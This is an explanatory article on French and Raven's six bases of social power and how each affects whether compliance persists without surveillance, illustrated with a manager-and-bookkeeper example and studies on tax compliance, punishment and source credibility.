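# French and Raven's bases of social power and the quality of compliance they produce

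## What social power is and how its bases are told apart

Social power is the ability of one party to change what another does, thinks or wants. In 1959 John French and Bertram Raven sorted power by its source, and many psychologists have used their classification ever since. People may get their way because they can punish or reward others, because they hold an office, or because others admire them or trust their knowledge. Raven later added information as a sixth source. The sorting matters because the source of power may determine what kind of obedience it produces. During an inspection, a worker who follows a safety rule only when the supervisor is present looks the same as one who follows it because she has seen what the machine can do to a hand.

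The agent is the person, group or system that exerts influence, and the target is the person who receives it. A base of power is the feature of their relationship that gives the agent influence, such as the agent signing the target's pay cheque or the target thinking the agent knows more. *Social influence and external feedback control in humans* (Weiß, Gollwitzer and Hewig, 2024) uses "influencer" where others use "agent", while Cartwright (1959), in *Studies in Social Power*, uses "agent" for both parties. Cartwright requires only that whatever exerts power be capable of acts, so a committee that issues an order can exert power, as a person can.

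### Power and its use

Power is a potential, and influence occurs when the agent uses it. Weiß and colleagues quote French and Raven's statement that influence is "kinetic power, just as power is potential influence". A manager who could dismiss a clerk has that power even when nobody is thinking about dismissal.

Cartwright describes the potential as a repertory of acts that the agent could perform at a given moment. The repertory depends partly on the agent's skill, resources and position. For example, a bribe takes money, and only an executive can issue an executive order. Unused acts still affect the target, who may flatter or avoid the agent, or try to have the most dangerous acts prohibited by law or a union contract.

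People who have power mostly use it. When Zander, Cohen and Stotland asked mental health professionals how much authority they had over various activities and how much they exercised, the correlations were all around 0.8 or higher. Both measures came from the same respondents, which probably inflated the correlations. In children's groups, Lippitt and colleagues found correlations of 0.35 to 0.66 between the power that others attributed to a child and how often the child tried to influence anyone. Some of the children who didn't use their power may not have known how much they had.

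### Lewin's definition, with numbers

The formal definition behind French and Raven's scheme comes from field theory, in which the psychologist Kurt Lewin explained behavior by all the forces acting on a person at one time. A force is any tendency to change, whatever its origin. Hunger exerts one, and so does a friend's suggestion. In *Field Theory in Social Science*, Lewin proposed measuring power as the greatest force the agent can induce in the target divided by the greatest resistance the target can offer.

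Cartwright kept the forces and changed the arithmetic. Every act by an agent may set up two forces in the target, one toward complying and one against. The strength of the act is the first minus the second, and the agent's power is the strength of the strongest act available:

power = the maximum, over all acts the agent could perform, of (complying force − resisting force)

Both forces must come from the same act. A hypothetical example shows why. A manager wants a bookkeeper to move the invoices from paper to a new computer system and can choose from four acts.

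| What the manager could do | Force toward complying | Resistance the act provokes | Strength of the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask politely | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Threaten dismissal | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Show her how many paper invoices went missing last month | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Mock her in front of colleagues | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The manager's power over the bookkeeper in this matter is 6. Subtracting the largest resistance in the table from the largest force would give 10 − 5 = 5, which is not the strength of any act available to the manager. Mockery has a negative strength because it leaves her keener on paper than before. If mockery were the only act available, the manager's power would be negative.

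The threat and the evidence give the manager equal power. The threat exerts more pressure, but it also provokes resentment, which the evidence hardly does. If a union agreement ruled out dismissal, the manager's power would still be 6 because the evidence would remain. Cartwright meant the definition to be neutral between fear and good reasons. He treats the threat of sanctions as one of several bases of power, whereas some other writers had treated it as the whole of power.

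Even with a power of 6, the manager may not get the invoices moved, because the bookkeeper may have her own reasons to prefer paper. Cartwright calls such reasons opposition, to distinguish them from the resistance that the manager's act itself provokes. If her attachment to paper has a force of 5, the manager's 6 outweighs it and she switches, but if it has a force of 8, she stays with paper. The manager has still influenced her in the second case, because she feels a new pull to switch and may waver or feel guilty, but the manager has not controlled her. Several well-known definitions of power, including Bertrand Russell's "production of intended effects", are definitions of control in Cartwright's terms.

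It also follows that power holds between a particular agent and a particular target, for a particular change, at a particular time. The manager may be able to change how the bookkeeper handles invoices but not how she votes, and the bookkeeper may have power over the manager too. Power does not always pass down a chain. A boss may be able to influence a secretary, and the secretary a husband, even though the boss cannot influence the husband. Power does pass down in some settings, such as a hierarchy where everyone at a higher level can directly influence everyone at a lower one.

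Nobody can measure such forces directly in units, and Cartwright concedes that the measurement problems are large, so researchers have used rougher measures. Lippitt and colleagues asked children at summer camps who was best at getting the others to do what he wanted. The answers were consistent, and the children named succeeded more often when they tried to influence someone.

Peyton, Zigarmi and Fowler (2019), in *Examining the Relationship Between Leaders' Power Use, Followers' Motivational Outlooks*, report that the most common definition of power today is unequal control over resources that people value. This definition fits wages and promotions well. It fits less well when a junior clerk changes the manager's mind by pointing out an error in the accounts, a case that the field-theory definition covers easily.

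### From five bases to six

A single figure for power doesn't show where the power came from, so French and Raven set out to identify its sources. Their chapter appeared in Cartwright's volume, which collected seven or eight years of work by the Michigan group. Cartwright opened the volume by complaining that social psychologists had been "soft" on power and preferred to study it in chickens and children.

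An experiment in the same volume shows why power needs to be divided into kinds, because liking, expertise and rank were related differently to influence in the same groups. French and Richard Snyder studied non-commissioned officers and the men under them. Officers whose men liked and accepted them changed more opinions (a correlation of 0.38), and so did officers whose men thought them expert (0.32). The authority that the men saw in the officer's rank showed no such relation. In a second task, sorting cards at speed, the experimenters held the officers' messages constant. Acceptance again correlated with influence, this time over output (0.42), but perceived authority did not (0.08). French and Snyder suspected that their measure of authority was at fault, or that the setting gave formal authority little scope. They also noted that a later experiment by French and Raven did find the effect,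 so they did not conclude that rank is powerless.

French and Raven's 1959 list had five bases of power: reward, coercive, legitimate, referent and expert. Raven later added informational power. The definitions below follow Peyton and colleagues and *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a paper on autonomous systems that uses the same six bases.

| Base | What gives the agent influence | Why the bookkeeper switches |
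|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent can provide something the target wants, on condition | There is a bonus for switching |
| Coercive | The agent can punish the target for refusing | She could lose her job |
| Legitimate | The target accepts that the agent has a right to direct her | Procedures are the manager's to set |
| Referent | The target identifies with the agent or wants to be like the agent | She admires the manager, who uses the system |
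| Expert | The target believes the agent knows more about the matter | The manager knows about accounts |
| Informational | The agent supplies facts or reasons that change the target's mind | She has seen the figures on lost invoices |

The last two rows, expert and informational power, are easy to confuse. With expert power, the bookkeeper relies on the manager's knowledge and need not follow the reasoning, whereas with informational power she has the reasoning and can judge it herself.

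Raven and his collaborators later divided some of the six bases, and Peyton and colleagues list the results. Reward and coercion each split into an impersonal form, such as pay or dismissal, and a personal form, such as the agent's approval or dislike. Legitimate power gained three variants: reciprocity (the target owes the agent a favor), equity (the target owes the agent compensation) and dependence (the agent needs help, and the target feels bound to give it). The changes were partly a reply to critics such as Philip Podsakoff and Chester Schriesheim, who had faulted the research on the original five bases because concepts overlapped and researchers sometimes measured a whole base with one questionnaire item.

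### Two questions that sort the bases

In the worked example, the threat and the evidence both had a strength of 6. Suppose that the bookkeeper has switched to the new system, that her liking for paper still has a strength of 5, and that the manager goes abroad for a month and cannot check. If she switched only to avoid dismissal and is sure nobody will find out, the threat no longer pushes her toward the new system, and she goes back to paper. If the figures on lost invoices convinced her, they still outweigh her preference, and she keeps using the new system. The numbers are stipulated, and whether people behave this way is a matter for experiment, but the example shows that measuring power at a single moment can miss whether compliance depends on being checked.

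The first question to ask about a change is whether it depends on the agent. A change is dependent if it lasts only while the target's relation to the agent supports it. The bookkeeper who works from the evidence could forget who showed it to her and carry on as before. But the bookkeeper who switched because the manager has the right to set procedures would no longer have a reason if the manager lost the post or reversed the instruction.

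A change that depends on the agent may also depend on surveillance, meaning that the agent can see whether the target has done what was asked. The dutiful bookkeeper uses the new system even when the manager is abroad, because she thinks she ought to. The frightened one needs a great deal of surveillance, or at least needs to believe she is being watched. Cartwright's rule of thumb is that observability seems to matter wherever the target's satisfaction depends on whether the agent judges that the target has complied. Bonuses and threats plainly fall under this rule. Some cases of admiration might too, if the target wants the admired person's approval and gets it only when that person is looking.

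These questions divide the bases differently from the common split between "hard" and "soft" power, which depends on how free the target feels to refuse. Peyton and colleagues follow that split, classing legitimate power as hard, along with reward and coercion, and expert, referent and informational power as soft. A sense of duty may leave a person feeling that she has little choice, yet still make her comply when nobody is watching.

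Both questions are about a particular change in a particular person, so the base of power can answer them only as far as the evidence shows what that base usually produces. For example, someone who first complied under threat may come to like the new system, and someone who heard an excellent argument may have gone along with it because the boss was making it.

### Outward conformity and private acceptance

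That nod is a problem for anyone who studies influence, because outward behavior is easier to observe than private belief. Surface compliance means doing what the agent wants only while the agent can see it and reward or punish it. Private acceptance means a change in what the target believes or wants. *Studies in Social Power* credits Leon Festinger with a distinction of this kind, and Herbert Kelman soon afterwards divided the ways people adopt opinions into compliance, identification and internalization. *The effects of social feedback on private opinions* notes that internalization corresponds most closely to private acceptance, and that a change in what people say publicly may reflect only group pressure.

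Most measures of conformity mix compliance with acceptance, according to Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*. Their own task compared people's behavior in public and in private. They counted conforming only in public as compliance, and conforming in both settings as acceptance. They found both in the same individuals, and compliance rose with the size of the majority.

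"Compliance" is therefore ambiguous. Kelman uses it for the shallow outcome, as do Sowden and colleagues, but in ordinary speech it covers any case of doing as one is asked. "Compliance quality" uses the ordinary sense and means how far compliance persists when nobody is watching, outlasts the agent's involvement, and reflects private acceptance.

Private acceptance, compliance without surveillance, and persistence often occur together, but not always. A taxpayer who thinks a tax is foolish may still pay it in full out of respect for the law, with no fear of an audit. The payment doesn't depend on surveillance, but the taxpayer's opinion of the tax hasn't changed. A person may also sincerely accept an argument in the morning and drop it by the evening after hearing a better one. High-quality compliance in this sense doesn't imply a good cause, since a convincing falsehood can also produce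 compliance that is privately accepted, lasting and independent of surveillance.

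## Reward and coercive power

Reward and coercion both work through what the target expects the agent to do next. The bookkeeper in the invoice example only has to expect a bonus if she switches to the new computer system or dismissal if she refuses. She doesn't have to think the system is any good, or that the manager has a right to impose it.

### From promise to compliance

To use reward power, the manager must control something the bookkeeper wants, such as a bonus, and be free to grant or withhold it. The bookkeeper must believe that the manager can get the bonus approved, will pay it if she complies, and won't pay it otherwise. Coercive power requires the same control over a harm and the same beliefs about when the harm will follow, including the easily overlooked belief that complying will prevent it. If she expects to lose her job whatever she does, the threat gives her no reason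 to comply.

Whether she complies then depends on a comparison. An incentive must exceed what the target would gain by refusing, as Oliver (1984), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives*, points out, and this holds for rewards and punishments alike. James Tedeschi and colleagues, whose work Oliver reviews, multiplied the value of the reward or punishment by the probability that it would arrive. If that probability depends on the agent finding out what the target did, the condition for compliance is roughly:

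probability that the agent finds out × size of the reward or punishment > what compliance costs the target

Suppose a bookkeeper considers the trouble of using the new system equivalent to losing €40 a month. A €100 bonus for using it or a €100 fine for not using it is enough if the manager has a 50% chance of finding out what she did, because the expected gain or loss is €50. If the chance is 25%, the expected gain or loss is only €25, and neither is enough. If the manager has no chance of finding out, neither has any effect, whatever its size. Compliance should therefore lapse when the person exerting power can't see it, a prediction that monitoring experiments test directly.

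The rules of one tax experiment can be used to calculate how much auditing it would take to deter people who cared only about their expected income. Hofmann, Hartl and colleagues (2017), in *Authorities' Coercive and Legitimate Power*, asked students to imagine paying a 40% income tax in a fictitious country, with a 15% chance of an audit. Evaders caught by an audit had to pay the missing tax plus a fine of the same amount. Compared with paying honestly, evading a euro of tax had an 85% chance of gaining the student a euro and a 15% chance of losing one, for an expected gain of 70 cents. To make evasion unprofitable on average, the authority would have had to audit half of all returns or set the fine at almost six times the evaded tax. A student who paid in full under the actual rules must have had a reason other than expected income, such as dislike of risk or a belief that people should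 pay.

Monitoring can also damage the relationship between agent and target. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Coercive Power* (2016) describes how the agent comes to suspect that the target complies only because of the monitoring, while the target feels distrusted, though both may be mistaken.

### What promises and threats cost the agent

A bonus and a fine of the same size can give a clerk the same financial incentive, but they affect the manager's budget differently. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin observed that promises tend to cost more when they succeed, and threats when they fail. If ten clerks comply, a manager who promised bonuses owes ten of them, while a manager who threatened fines has none to impose. People who expect a threat to work may therefore make it very large, assuming they will never have to carry it out. Successful threats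 are also hard to observe, because no punishment follows.

Oliver tested the difference in a bargaining game with one strong player and four weak ones. The strong player could win by pairing with any weak player, but the weak players could win without the strong one only if all four held together. If the prize is 100 points and the four share it equally, each gets 25. The strong player can tempt one of them away by offering anything from 26 to almost 100, so an incentive must be worth 75 points to be sure of keeping a weak player in the group. Rewarding all four would take 300 points, three times the prize, but punishing a single defector would take only 75.

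In the experiment, 54 groups of four people played the weak roles against a confederate of the experimenter, with low, medium or high levels of reward and punishment available. As Oliver had predicted, punishments significantly increased cooperation and rewards did not. Having punishments available also hurt many groups, because it raised the risk of spiraling retaliation. Punishment has an advantage only in tasks that need nearly everyone to cooperate. In the studies of individual compliance that Oliver reviewed, rewards worked at least as well as punishments.

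### Reasons to hide or leave

A bookkeeper who wants a bonus for giving up paper invoices has good reason to make sure the manager notices that she has switched. One who fears dismissal can protect herself by switching, hiding her paper invoices or finding another job. An agent who relies on coercion therefore has to prevent people from hiding noncompliance or leaving, as well as control the punishment. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that keeping people from leaving often takes effort, and that people who are punished too much are likely to look for somewhere better.

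Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee found a strong association between punishment and concealment in young children. The University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) describes their study of three- and four-year-olds at two private schools in one West African neighborhood. At one school, staff beat, slapped and pinched children in public, even for forgetting a pencil. The other used time-outs and scolding. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy and then left the room, and most children at both schools peeked. When asked about it, nearly all the peekers from the harsh school lied, compared with just over half from the other. Liars from the harsh school were also better at keeping up the story. Some pretended not to know what the toy was, while other children blurted out its name. The children were not randomly assigned to the schools, so differences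 between their families may explain part of the gap.

Reward gives the target less reason to escape than coercion does, but it doesn't make the target honest. John Thibaut and Harold Kelley argued that an agent who uses rewards doesn't need to monitor the target at all, because the target will bring proof of compliance. Baldwin thought this was overstated, since the target may misunderstand what the agent wants, not bother to collect the proof, or fake it. Rewards can also encourage opposition, because an agent known for buying off opponents gives other people a reason to become opponents.

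### Liking, resistance and legitimacy

French and Raven predicted in 1959 that coercion would make the target like the agent less and resist more, while reward would increase liking and provoke little resistance. Baldwin, citing their chapter among others, hypothesized that people whom an agent threatens today will be less willing to cooperate with that agent in future, which he calls a "scar effect." He also expected threats to reduce cooperation on unrelated matters, and he offered both ideas for political scientists to test. Legitimacy should lessen the damage, so that a fine from someone with a right to impose it causes less resentment than the same fine from a bully.

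In an experiment that Oliver summarizes, French and colleagues found in 1960 that a supervisor's power to fine a worker increased production but, as expected, made the worker like the supervisor less. In Cartwright's terms, the pressure to comply outweighed whatever resistance the fines provoked. Other experiments in Oliver's review show that resentment can go beyond dislike. People retaliated against those who had harmed them even when they could gain nothing by it and could not prevent further attacks.

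Punishment can fail for reasons other than resentment, however. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson studied games in which players contribute to a common pot. They found that weak punishment, announced in advance, reduced cooperation below the level reached with no punishment, but found little evidence that players held back out of spite.

Studies of taxpayers have found mixed results on trust. In *Enhancing Tax Compliance through Coercive and Legitimate Power of Tax Authorities*, Hofmann, Gangl and colleagues (2014) had 62 taxpayers read about a strict and a lenient tax authority in a fictitious country, with the order varied between participants. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 6.

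| Average answer | Lenient, then strict | Strict, then lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to pay honestly | 4.13, then 4.88 | 5.08, then 4.14 |
| Pays because forced to | 2.90, then 3.99 | 4.01, then 2.97 |
| Trusts the authority without reflection | 2.17, then 2.23 | 1.88, then 1.90 |

Strictness raised both the intention to pay and the feeling of being forced, but it hardly affected unreflective trust, which the researchers had expected to fall. The study can't separate the effects of coercion and reward because its description of the strict authority combined severe sanctions with large financial rewards for correct returns. The rewards may have offset some of the damage that the sanctions would have done alone. The study also measured what people said they would do rather than what they paid.

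The evidence on legitimacy mostly supports the prediction. In 2017 experiments on taxes and insurance claims, Hofmann and colleagues found that coercive power made relations with the authority seem more hostile, while legitimate power made them seem less hostile. Legitimate power here included expertise and helpful information as well as the authority's right to its position, so the effect cannot be attributed to that right alone. Unexpectedly, legitimate power also made people feel more compelled to comply.

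The effect of punishment also depends on what the agent gains from it and how the agent got the power to punish. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee but not when they profited from punishing. According to *Strike one hundred to educate one*, a 2021 paper on collective sanctions, punishment by a central authority works better than punishment by peers if the group has elected the authority.

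But fair procedures may not be enough to make a punisher seem legitimate. In the five experiments of *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, Alam and Rai found that people who morally approved of the punished act saw the punisher as less legitimate, which made them less willing to obey the law in general. Approval of the act affected legitimacy more than the fairness of the punisher's procedures did. An authority can thus lose legitimacy by using coercive power to punish acts that people think are right. In an earlier experiment, Oliver found that even justified punishment can provoke retaliation.

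### Fines and frowns

Raven later distinguished impersonal from personal forms of reward and coercion. Impersonal forms depend on the agent's resources or authority, as when a manager needs a budget to pay a bonus or the authority to dismiss someone. The personal forms, approval and disapproval, require almost no resources and no office, so friends can also coerce each other by teasing or leaving someone out. But personal forms work only on someone who cares what the agent thinks. A bookkeeper who despises her manager still loses money when she is fined, but she may not mind the manager's disapproval and may even enjoy it.

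If French and Raven were right about liking, personal coercion should weaken with use. Each rebuke makes the bookkeeper like the manager a little less, so the next one will hurt less. Praise should tend to become more effective with use. Fines don't weaken in this way, because money keeps its value however she feels about the person who takes it.

Personal reward still depends on surveillance, because managers can't praise compliance they don't know about. Referent power is otherwise similar but doesn't have this limit. A bookkeeper who wants the manager's approval has a reason to use the new system when the manager will notice, but if she wants to be like the manager, she has a reason to use it even when she is alone.

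### When the bonus doesn't come

Suppose the manager has paid the bookkeeper €100 every month for using the new system and now says there will be no bonus unless she also works on Saturdays. According to Baldwin, whether this is an offer or a threat depends on what she expected just before the manager spoke. A reward is better than what she expected, and a punishment is worse. Losing the €100 is therefore a punishment if she was counting on it, but if she thought the payments had ended last month, the manager has offered her a reward. By the same reasoning, a €100 bonus disappoints someone who expected €200.

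Baldwin argued that a promise need not contain a threat. Some theorists had concluded that it always does, because promising a bonus for compliance implies withholding it for refusal. But when a manager first offers a bookkeeper a bonus, refusing leaves her no worse off than she expected to be. Withholding the bonus deprives her of something only once she has come to rely on it. An agent can therefore promise without threatening, as long as the target understands that refusing means only going without a new benefit. If the same payment is repeated every month, however, reward power can turn into coercive power even though the agent does nothing different.

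Employers can create the same difference through wording alone. A firm might pay €10 for each of ten batches of invoices, or credit the worker with €100 and deduct €10 for each batch left undone. Someone who finishes seven batches gets €70 either way. *Employee incentives*, a review of such contracts, reports that workers see the penalty version as more unfair and controlling, and that some evidence shows they cheat more under it. One would expect these side effects from coercion.

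Workers don't always avoid penalty contracts. In the recruitment experiment *Your Loss Is My Gain* (2014), they were 25 percent more likely to accept the penalty version, which raised performance by 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the evidence that penalty contracts raise output comes from laboratories, and the average gain in field experiments is close to zero.

Withholding a reward can also provoke coercion. In *Dependence and risk*, Molm (2010) describes exchange relationships in which people strategically punish partners who have failed to reward them. But in *The structural determination of power use*, Molm (2010) reports that people in every position seldom used coercion in her experiments, however much power they had. She thinks this is the immediate reason the power to punish had such weak effects.

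Expectations don't settle every case, because people can come to expect mistreatment. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day offers to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. Compared with what usually happens, the owner is offering a reward. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that Nozick also used a second baseline, what morality requires, under which nobody would beat or own the slave. Nozick held that the baseline that counts is the one the recipient would prefer, which makes the proposal a threat. Others have argued that even a genuine offer can coerce. In David Zimmerman's example, which Kiener also discusses, an employer offers someone a badly paid job while preventing that person from looking for work elsewhere. The wage is a reward by Baldwin's test if the worker expected no income, but the employer helped create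 that expectation.

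## Legitimate, referent, expert and informational power

A bookkeeper who wants a bonus or fears for her job complies because of what she expects the manager to do next. With the other four bases, she complies because of what she thinks of the manager or of the new computer system, and her opinion doesn't change when the manager leaves the room.

### Legitimate power

Under legitimate power, the target complies because she thinks she ought to, based on a norm she held before the agent asked for anything. Peyton and colleagues report that the strength of this power comes from the values the target has internalized about the agent's right to lead. An agent can appeal to these values but can't produce them on the spot. An outsider appointed to manage a cooperative that has always elected its own managers may find that the title gives no authority.

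Position is the most familiar source of legitimate power. *Pharmaceutical engagement and policy development*, the second part of *Pharmaceutical Policy*, attributes this power to a place in the hierarchy, not to the person who holds it. When a manager retires, the power therefore passes to the successor. The position also limits what its holder can legitimately demand. A manager can tell a bookkeeper how to file invoices but not whom to marry, and an order that goes too far may lead the bookkeeper to question other orders that don't. An agent can lose legitimacy while still in office if the target rejects the way the agent got the job or, as Alam and Rai found with punishment, morally approves of what the agent punishes.

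Three other obligations can give legitimate power to someone who holds no office. In 1960 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner proposed that almost every society has a norm of reciprocity, under which people should help those who have helped them. According to the encyclopedia entry *Reciprocity, Norm of*, he exempted only the very young, the sick and the old. If a colleague who once covered the bookkeeper's shift asks her to try the new system, she will feel some pressure to agree. This resembles reward power, but the colleague has already done the favor and can't take it back, so the bookkeeper gets nothing for complying except having returned the favor.

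The size of the favor limits what the colleague can ask. Among people of similar status, the norm leads people to give about as much as they receive, according to a psychology textbook from Macmillan. In return for one covered shift, she might spend an afternoon on unfamiliar software, but she would hardly work every Saturday for a year. The colleague loses this power once she has repaid the favor, and may lose it sooner if she decides that the colleague did the favor only to get something back.

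Equity also creates a debt, but one that comes from harm or unequal effort. If fixing the bookkeeper's mistake took up the manager's weekend, the manager can ask her to learn the new system to make up for it. She may feel that she owes the manager only a weekend's worth of trouble.

People can have power over those they depend on. Under the norm of social responsibility, people should help those who depend on them. A trainee who can't finish his work until the bookkeeper enters her invoices may get her to do it because he has no other way to manage, even though he controls nothing she wants. His claim covers only what he needs, and it ends when he can manage alone or she finds out that he always could.

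A sense of obligation should make compliance steadier than fear does. In *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers* (2015), Gangl, Hofmann and Kirchler argue that coercion works only while the authority keeps exerting it, so people who paid out of fear will start to evade when the authority weakens. They expect taxpayers who see the authority as legitimate and competent to want the tax system to run smoothly, and to keep paying after a single case of poor service. Their argument is theoretical, and they use "legitimate power" to cover referent, expert and informational power as well as the authority's accepted right to influence taxpayers.

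Steady influence may still be weak. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) compared meta-analyses of attempts to change behavior. Among those that targeted people's social surroundings, programs to make institutions more trustworthy had the second-smallest effect, ahead of only legal and administrative sanctions. Policies that gave people easier access to the behavior had the largest. However, these programs tried to raise trust, so the ranking is little evidence about the influence of an authority that people already accept.

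### Referent power

According to Peyton and colleagues, referent power is stronger the more that identifying with the agent improves the target's sense of who she is. The agent doesn't have to ask for anything. An apprentice who admires a joiner may start sharpening chisels the joiner's way and wearing a pencil behind the same ear, without the joiner noticing.

Groups can also have referent power. Someone who has just joined a cycling club and likes to think of herself as a serious cyclist may start riding in the rain because that is what members do, even if no individual member cares whether she rides.

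Because admiration is for a person rather than a subject, it can give an agent influence well beyond what the agent knows about. AllPsych's *Our View of Self & Others* gives the example of a request from a hero or a favorite movie star, which people are very likely to grant. The star needn't know anything about the matter. Andrews University's *French & Raven Power Taxonomy*, a course page on leadership, rates commitment as likely when the target believes the request is important to the leader, and mere compliance as possible when it seems unimportant.

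People can also borrow referent power. The pharmaceutical policy paper suggests that pharmacists who want to influence policy can associate their views with those of leading individuals. The borrowed influence presumably lasts only as long as those individuals' reputations.

An agent with referent power also has to keep up the behavior. If the admired manager goes back to paper, the bookkeeper has a reason to go back too, even though nobody has withdrawn the instruction. A quarrel, a scandal or a new circle of friends can end the identification. The effect can also reverse when the target wants to be *unlike* someone. For example, a teenager may drop a band because his parents have started to like it.

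### Expert power and the distrusted expert

A target who relies on an expert believes that the expert knows the answer and will give it honestly. Carl Hovland and colleagues called these two qualities expertise and trustworthiness. Their framework was the most common in the research on online health claims that Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *The effect of source expertise*.

Expert power is limited to particular topics because it depends on how much the target thinks the agent knows about each one. According to AllPsych, a physician has more power than a plumber in a medical emergency, but not when the pipes explode. A famous physicist may sway people about diets if they believe the physicist understands nutrition. Patients and carers, whom researchers usually class as nonexperts, may know things about living with an illness that a doctor does not.

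To measure expert power separately from informational power, researchers have to keep the message the same and change only its source. Most of the experiments that Simmonds and colleagues pooled did this, for instance by showing people a health claim under either a doctor's name or an ordinary user's. Across 16 comparisons, the expert's version was more persuasive by 0.20 standard deviations. This means that a random person who saw the expert's version would find the claim more convincing than a random person who saw the other version about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the source made no difference. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), and the studies varied a great deal. Experts may also be more persuasive in a clinic than on social media, where credentials are easy to fake. In 2022, for example, Twitter (now X) began selling its verification badge to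 any user with a confirmed phone number.

Expert power should matter most to people who have no other basis for an opinion. Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, pooled 54 sets of data from experiments that attributed a message to a credible or a noncredible source and then measured attitudes at least twice. Most theories of persuasion predict that credibility will matter more when people are less able or less motivated to think about the message. The pooled data supported this only for people who had no earlier attitude and couldn't form one from the message. Even for them, the effect of credibility decayed rapidly by the later measurement, on average about two weeks after the message, so an opinion based on an expert's word can fade even if nothing about the expert has changed.

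A target who trusts an expert's knowledge but not the expert's honesty may have reason to do the opposite of what the expert advises, and that reason grows stronger the more the expert seems to know. Suppose a buyer is choosing between two used cars, one of which has a bad gearbox. If the salesman knows no more than she does, the car he recommends has a 50% chance of being the bad one, and she can ignore him. If she is sure that he knows which is which, and thinks there is a 70% chance that he wants to get rid of the bad one, the car he recommends has a 70% chance of being bad, so she should buy the other. If she thinks there is only a 50% chance that he knows, the figure falls to 60%.

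Evidence of such reversals in health advice is thin. Simmonds and colleagues found four papers on whether experts lose their advantage when other signs of credibility count against them, and in two of them experts were *less* persuasive than nonexperts. In one, the expert was a doctor with few Twitter followers. In the other, the expert advised people to get an HIV test through a phone app that wasn't available. Neither result shows that people suspected the experts' motives. A doctor with few followers, for example, may simply not look like a real doctor. In one of the two papers without this pattern, people who watched a TikTok video on depression and suicide still found a self-described clinical psychologist less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom, and citing a scientific reference didn't help the psychologist.

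Expert power also shrinks as the target learns, even if the expert knows as much as before. *The Erosion of Professional Authority*, a paper from the 1970s, described how media coverage of health, do-it-yourself medical guides and self-care training for chronic patients were challenging the authority of American physicians.

The expert also has to keep the target's trust. According to the University of Illinois' *'Sleeper effect' accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources*, even a weak argument from a credible source can gain influence over time, but only if the source stays credible.

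### The same instruction with and without reasons

An electrician tells a householder not to run her heater from the extension lead in the hall. She knows nothing about wiring but plugs the heater into the wall because she trusts the electrician's word, which makes this an example of expert power. Suppose the electrician also explains that the heater draws 13 amps, that the lead's limit is 10, and that an overloaded lead can overheat and start a fire. If she confirms both figures on the labels and moves the heater for that reason, she is responding to informational power.

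The difference appears when something changes. With only the instruction, she has to ask or guess whether she may use the lead for a phone charger, or whether a heavier lead would be safe for the heater. With the reasons, she can work out that the charger is fine, that a tumble dryer may not be, and that a 13-amp lead would do for the heater. If a neighbor then tells her that the electrician never qualified, the bare instruction loses most of its force, but the reasons still hold because the numbers on the labels haven't changed.

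Most explanations mix expert and informational power. The householder checked the amps, but she took it on trust that an overloaded lead can start a fire. If she had been unable to read the labels, she would have taken everything on trust, and the explanation would have relied on expert power alone. Informational power requires that the target can follow the reasons and has grounds other than the agent's word for believing the facts. Herbert Kelman drew the distinction differently, because he treated an agent's credibility as a route to internalization.

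### How far information reaches

Anyone can have informational power, because the target accepts the content and not the person. The pharmaceutical policy paper gives the example of a pharmacist who publishes a safety notice after a number of adverse events and so is likely to influence later practice. Even the most junior pharmacist could do this. The influence also extends to whatever follows from the content, including conclusions that the agent never thought of or wouldn't welcome. For instance, the householder may notice that the electrician's workshop is a fire risk.

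Arguments can eventually persuade even people who distrust their source. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled studies in which people received a message along with a reason to discount it, such as a noncredible source. People found the message more convincing later than at first when both the arguments and the reason for discounting them had made a strong initial impact. The increase was larger among people who were better able or more motivated to think about the message. One explanation is that people remember an argument longer than they remember where it came from. As a result, they may end up believing someone they were right to distrust.

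Informational power ends when the target meets better evidence, finds a mistake in the reasoning or forgets the reasons. A more basic weakness is that people can accept information and not act on it. In Albarracín and colleagues' ranking of attempts to change individuals, those that targeted knowledge came last, with negligible effects on behavior. Educational approaches to climate change mitigation had an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. Information about vaccines multiplied the odds of vaccination by 1.04, which would raise uptake from 50% to only 51%. Trying to correct misinformation didn't raise uptake.

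Part of the reason may be that the facts had little to do with why people acted as they did. Knowing about the effects of alcohol may not matter to someone who drinks because friends do. Knowledge of HIV was almost unrelated to condom use, with a correlation of 0.06. These results concern teaching facts in general, and an agent who answers the particular doubt holding one person back may do better. But they suggest that the bookkeeper could study the figures on lost invoices, agree with them all, and go on using paper.

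### Without surveillance but not without the agent

Raven held that legitimate, referent and expert power need no surveillance but still depend on the agent, and that only informational power produces a change that can last without the agent. If the bookkeeper complies out of duty, admiration or trust in the manager's knowledge, her compliance doesn't depend on the chance of being found out, as it does with bonuses and threats. Even in secret, going back to paper would breach her duty, make her less like the manager and, as far as she knows, be a mistake.

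But all three reasons depend on the manager, so the employee can lose them if the manager leaves the post, behaves disgracefully or turns out to have faked an accounting qualification. The figures on lost invoices would still give her a reason to comply in any of these cases.

The same dependence appears when the agent changes their mind. A manager who relied on expertise can usually get the bookkeeper to go back to paper by announcing a new opinion, but one who convinced her with evidence will need new evidence or another base of power.

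In practice people have mixed motives, which make these distinctions less clear. Someone with a sense of duty may also want a reputation for it, and so work harder when others are watching.

### A doctor, a patient and a tablet

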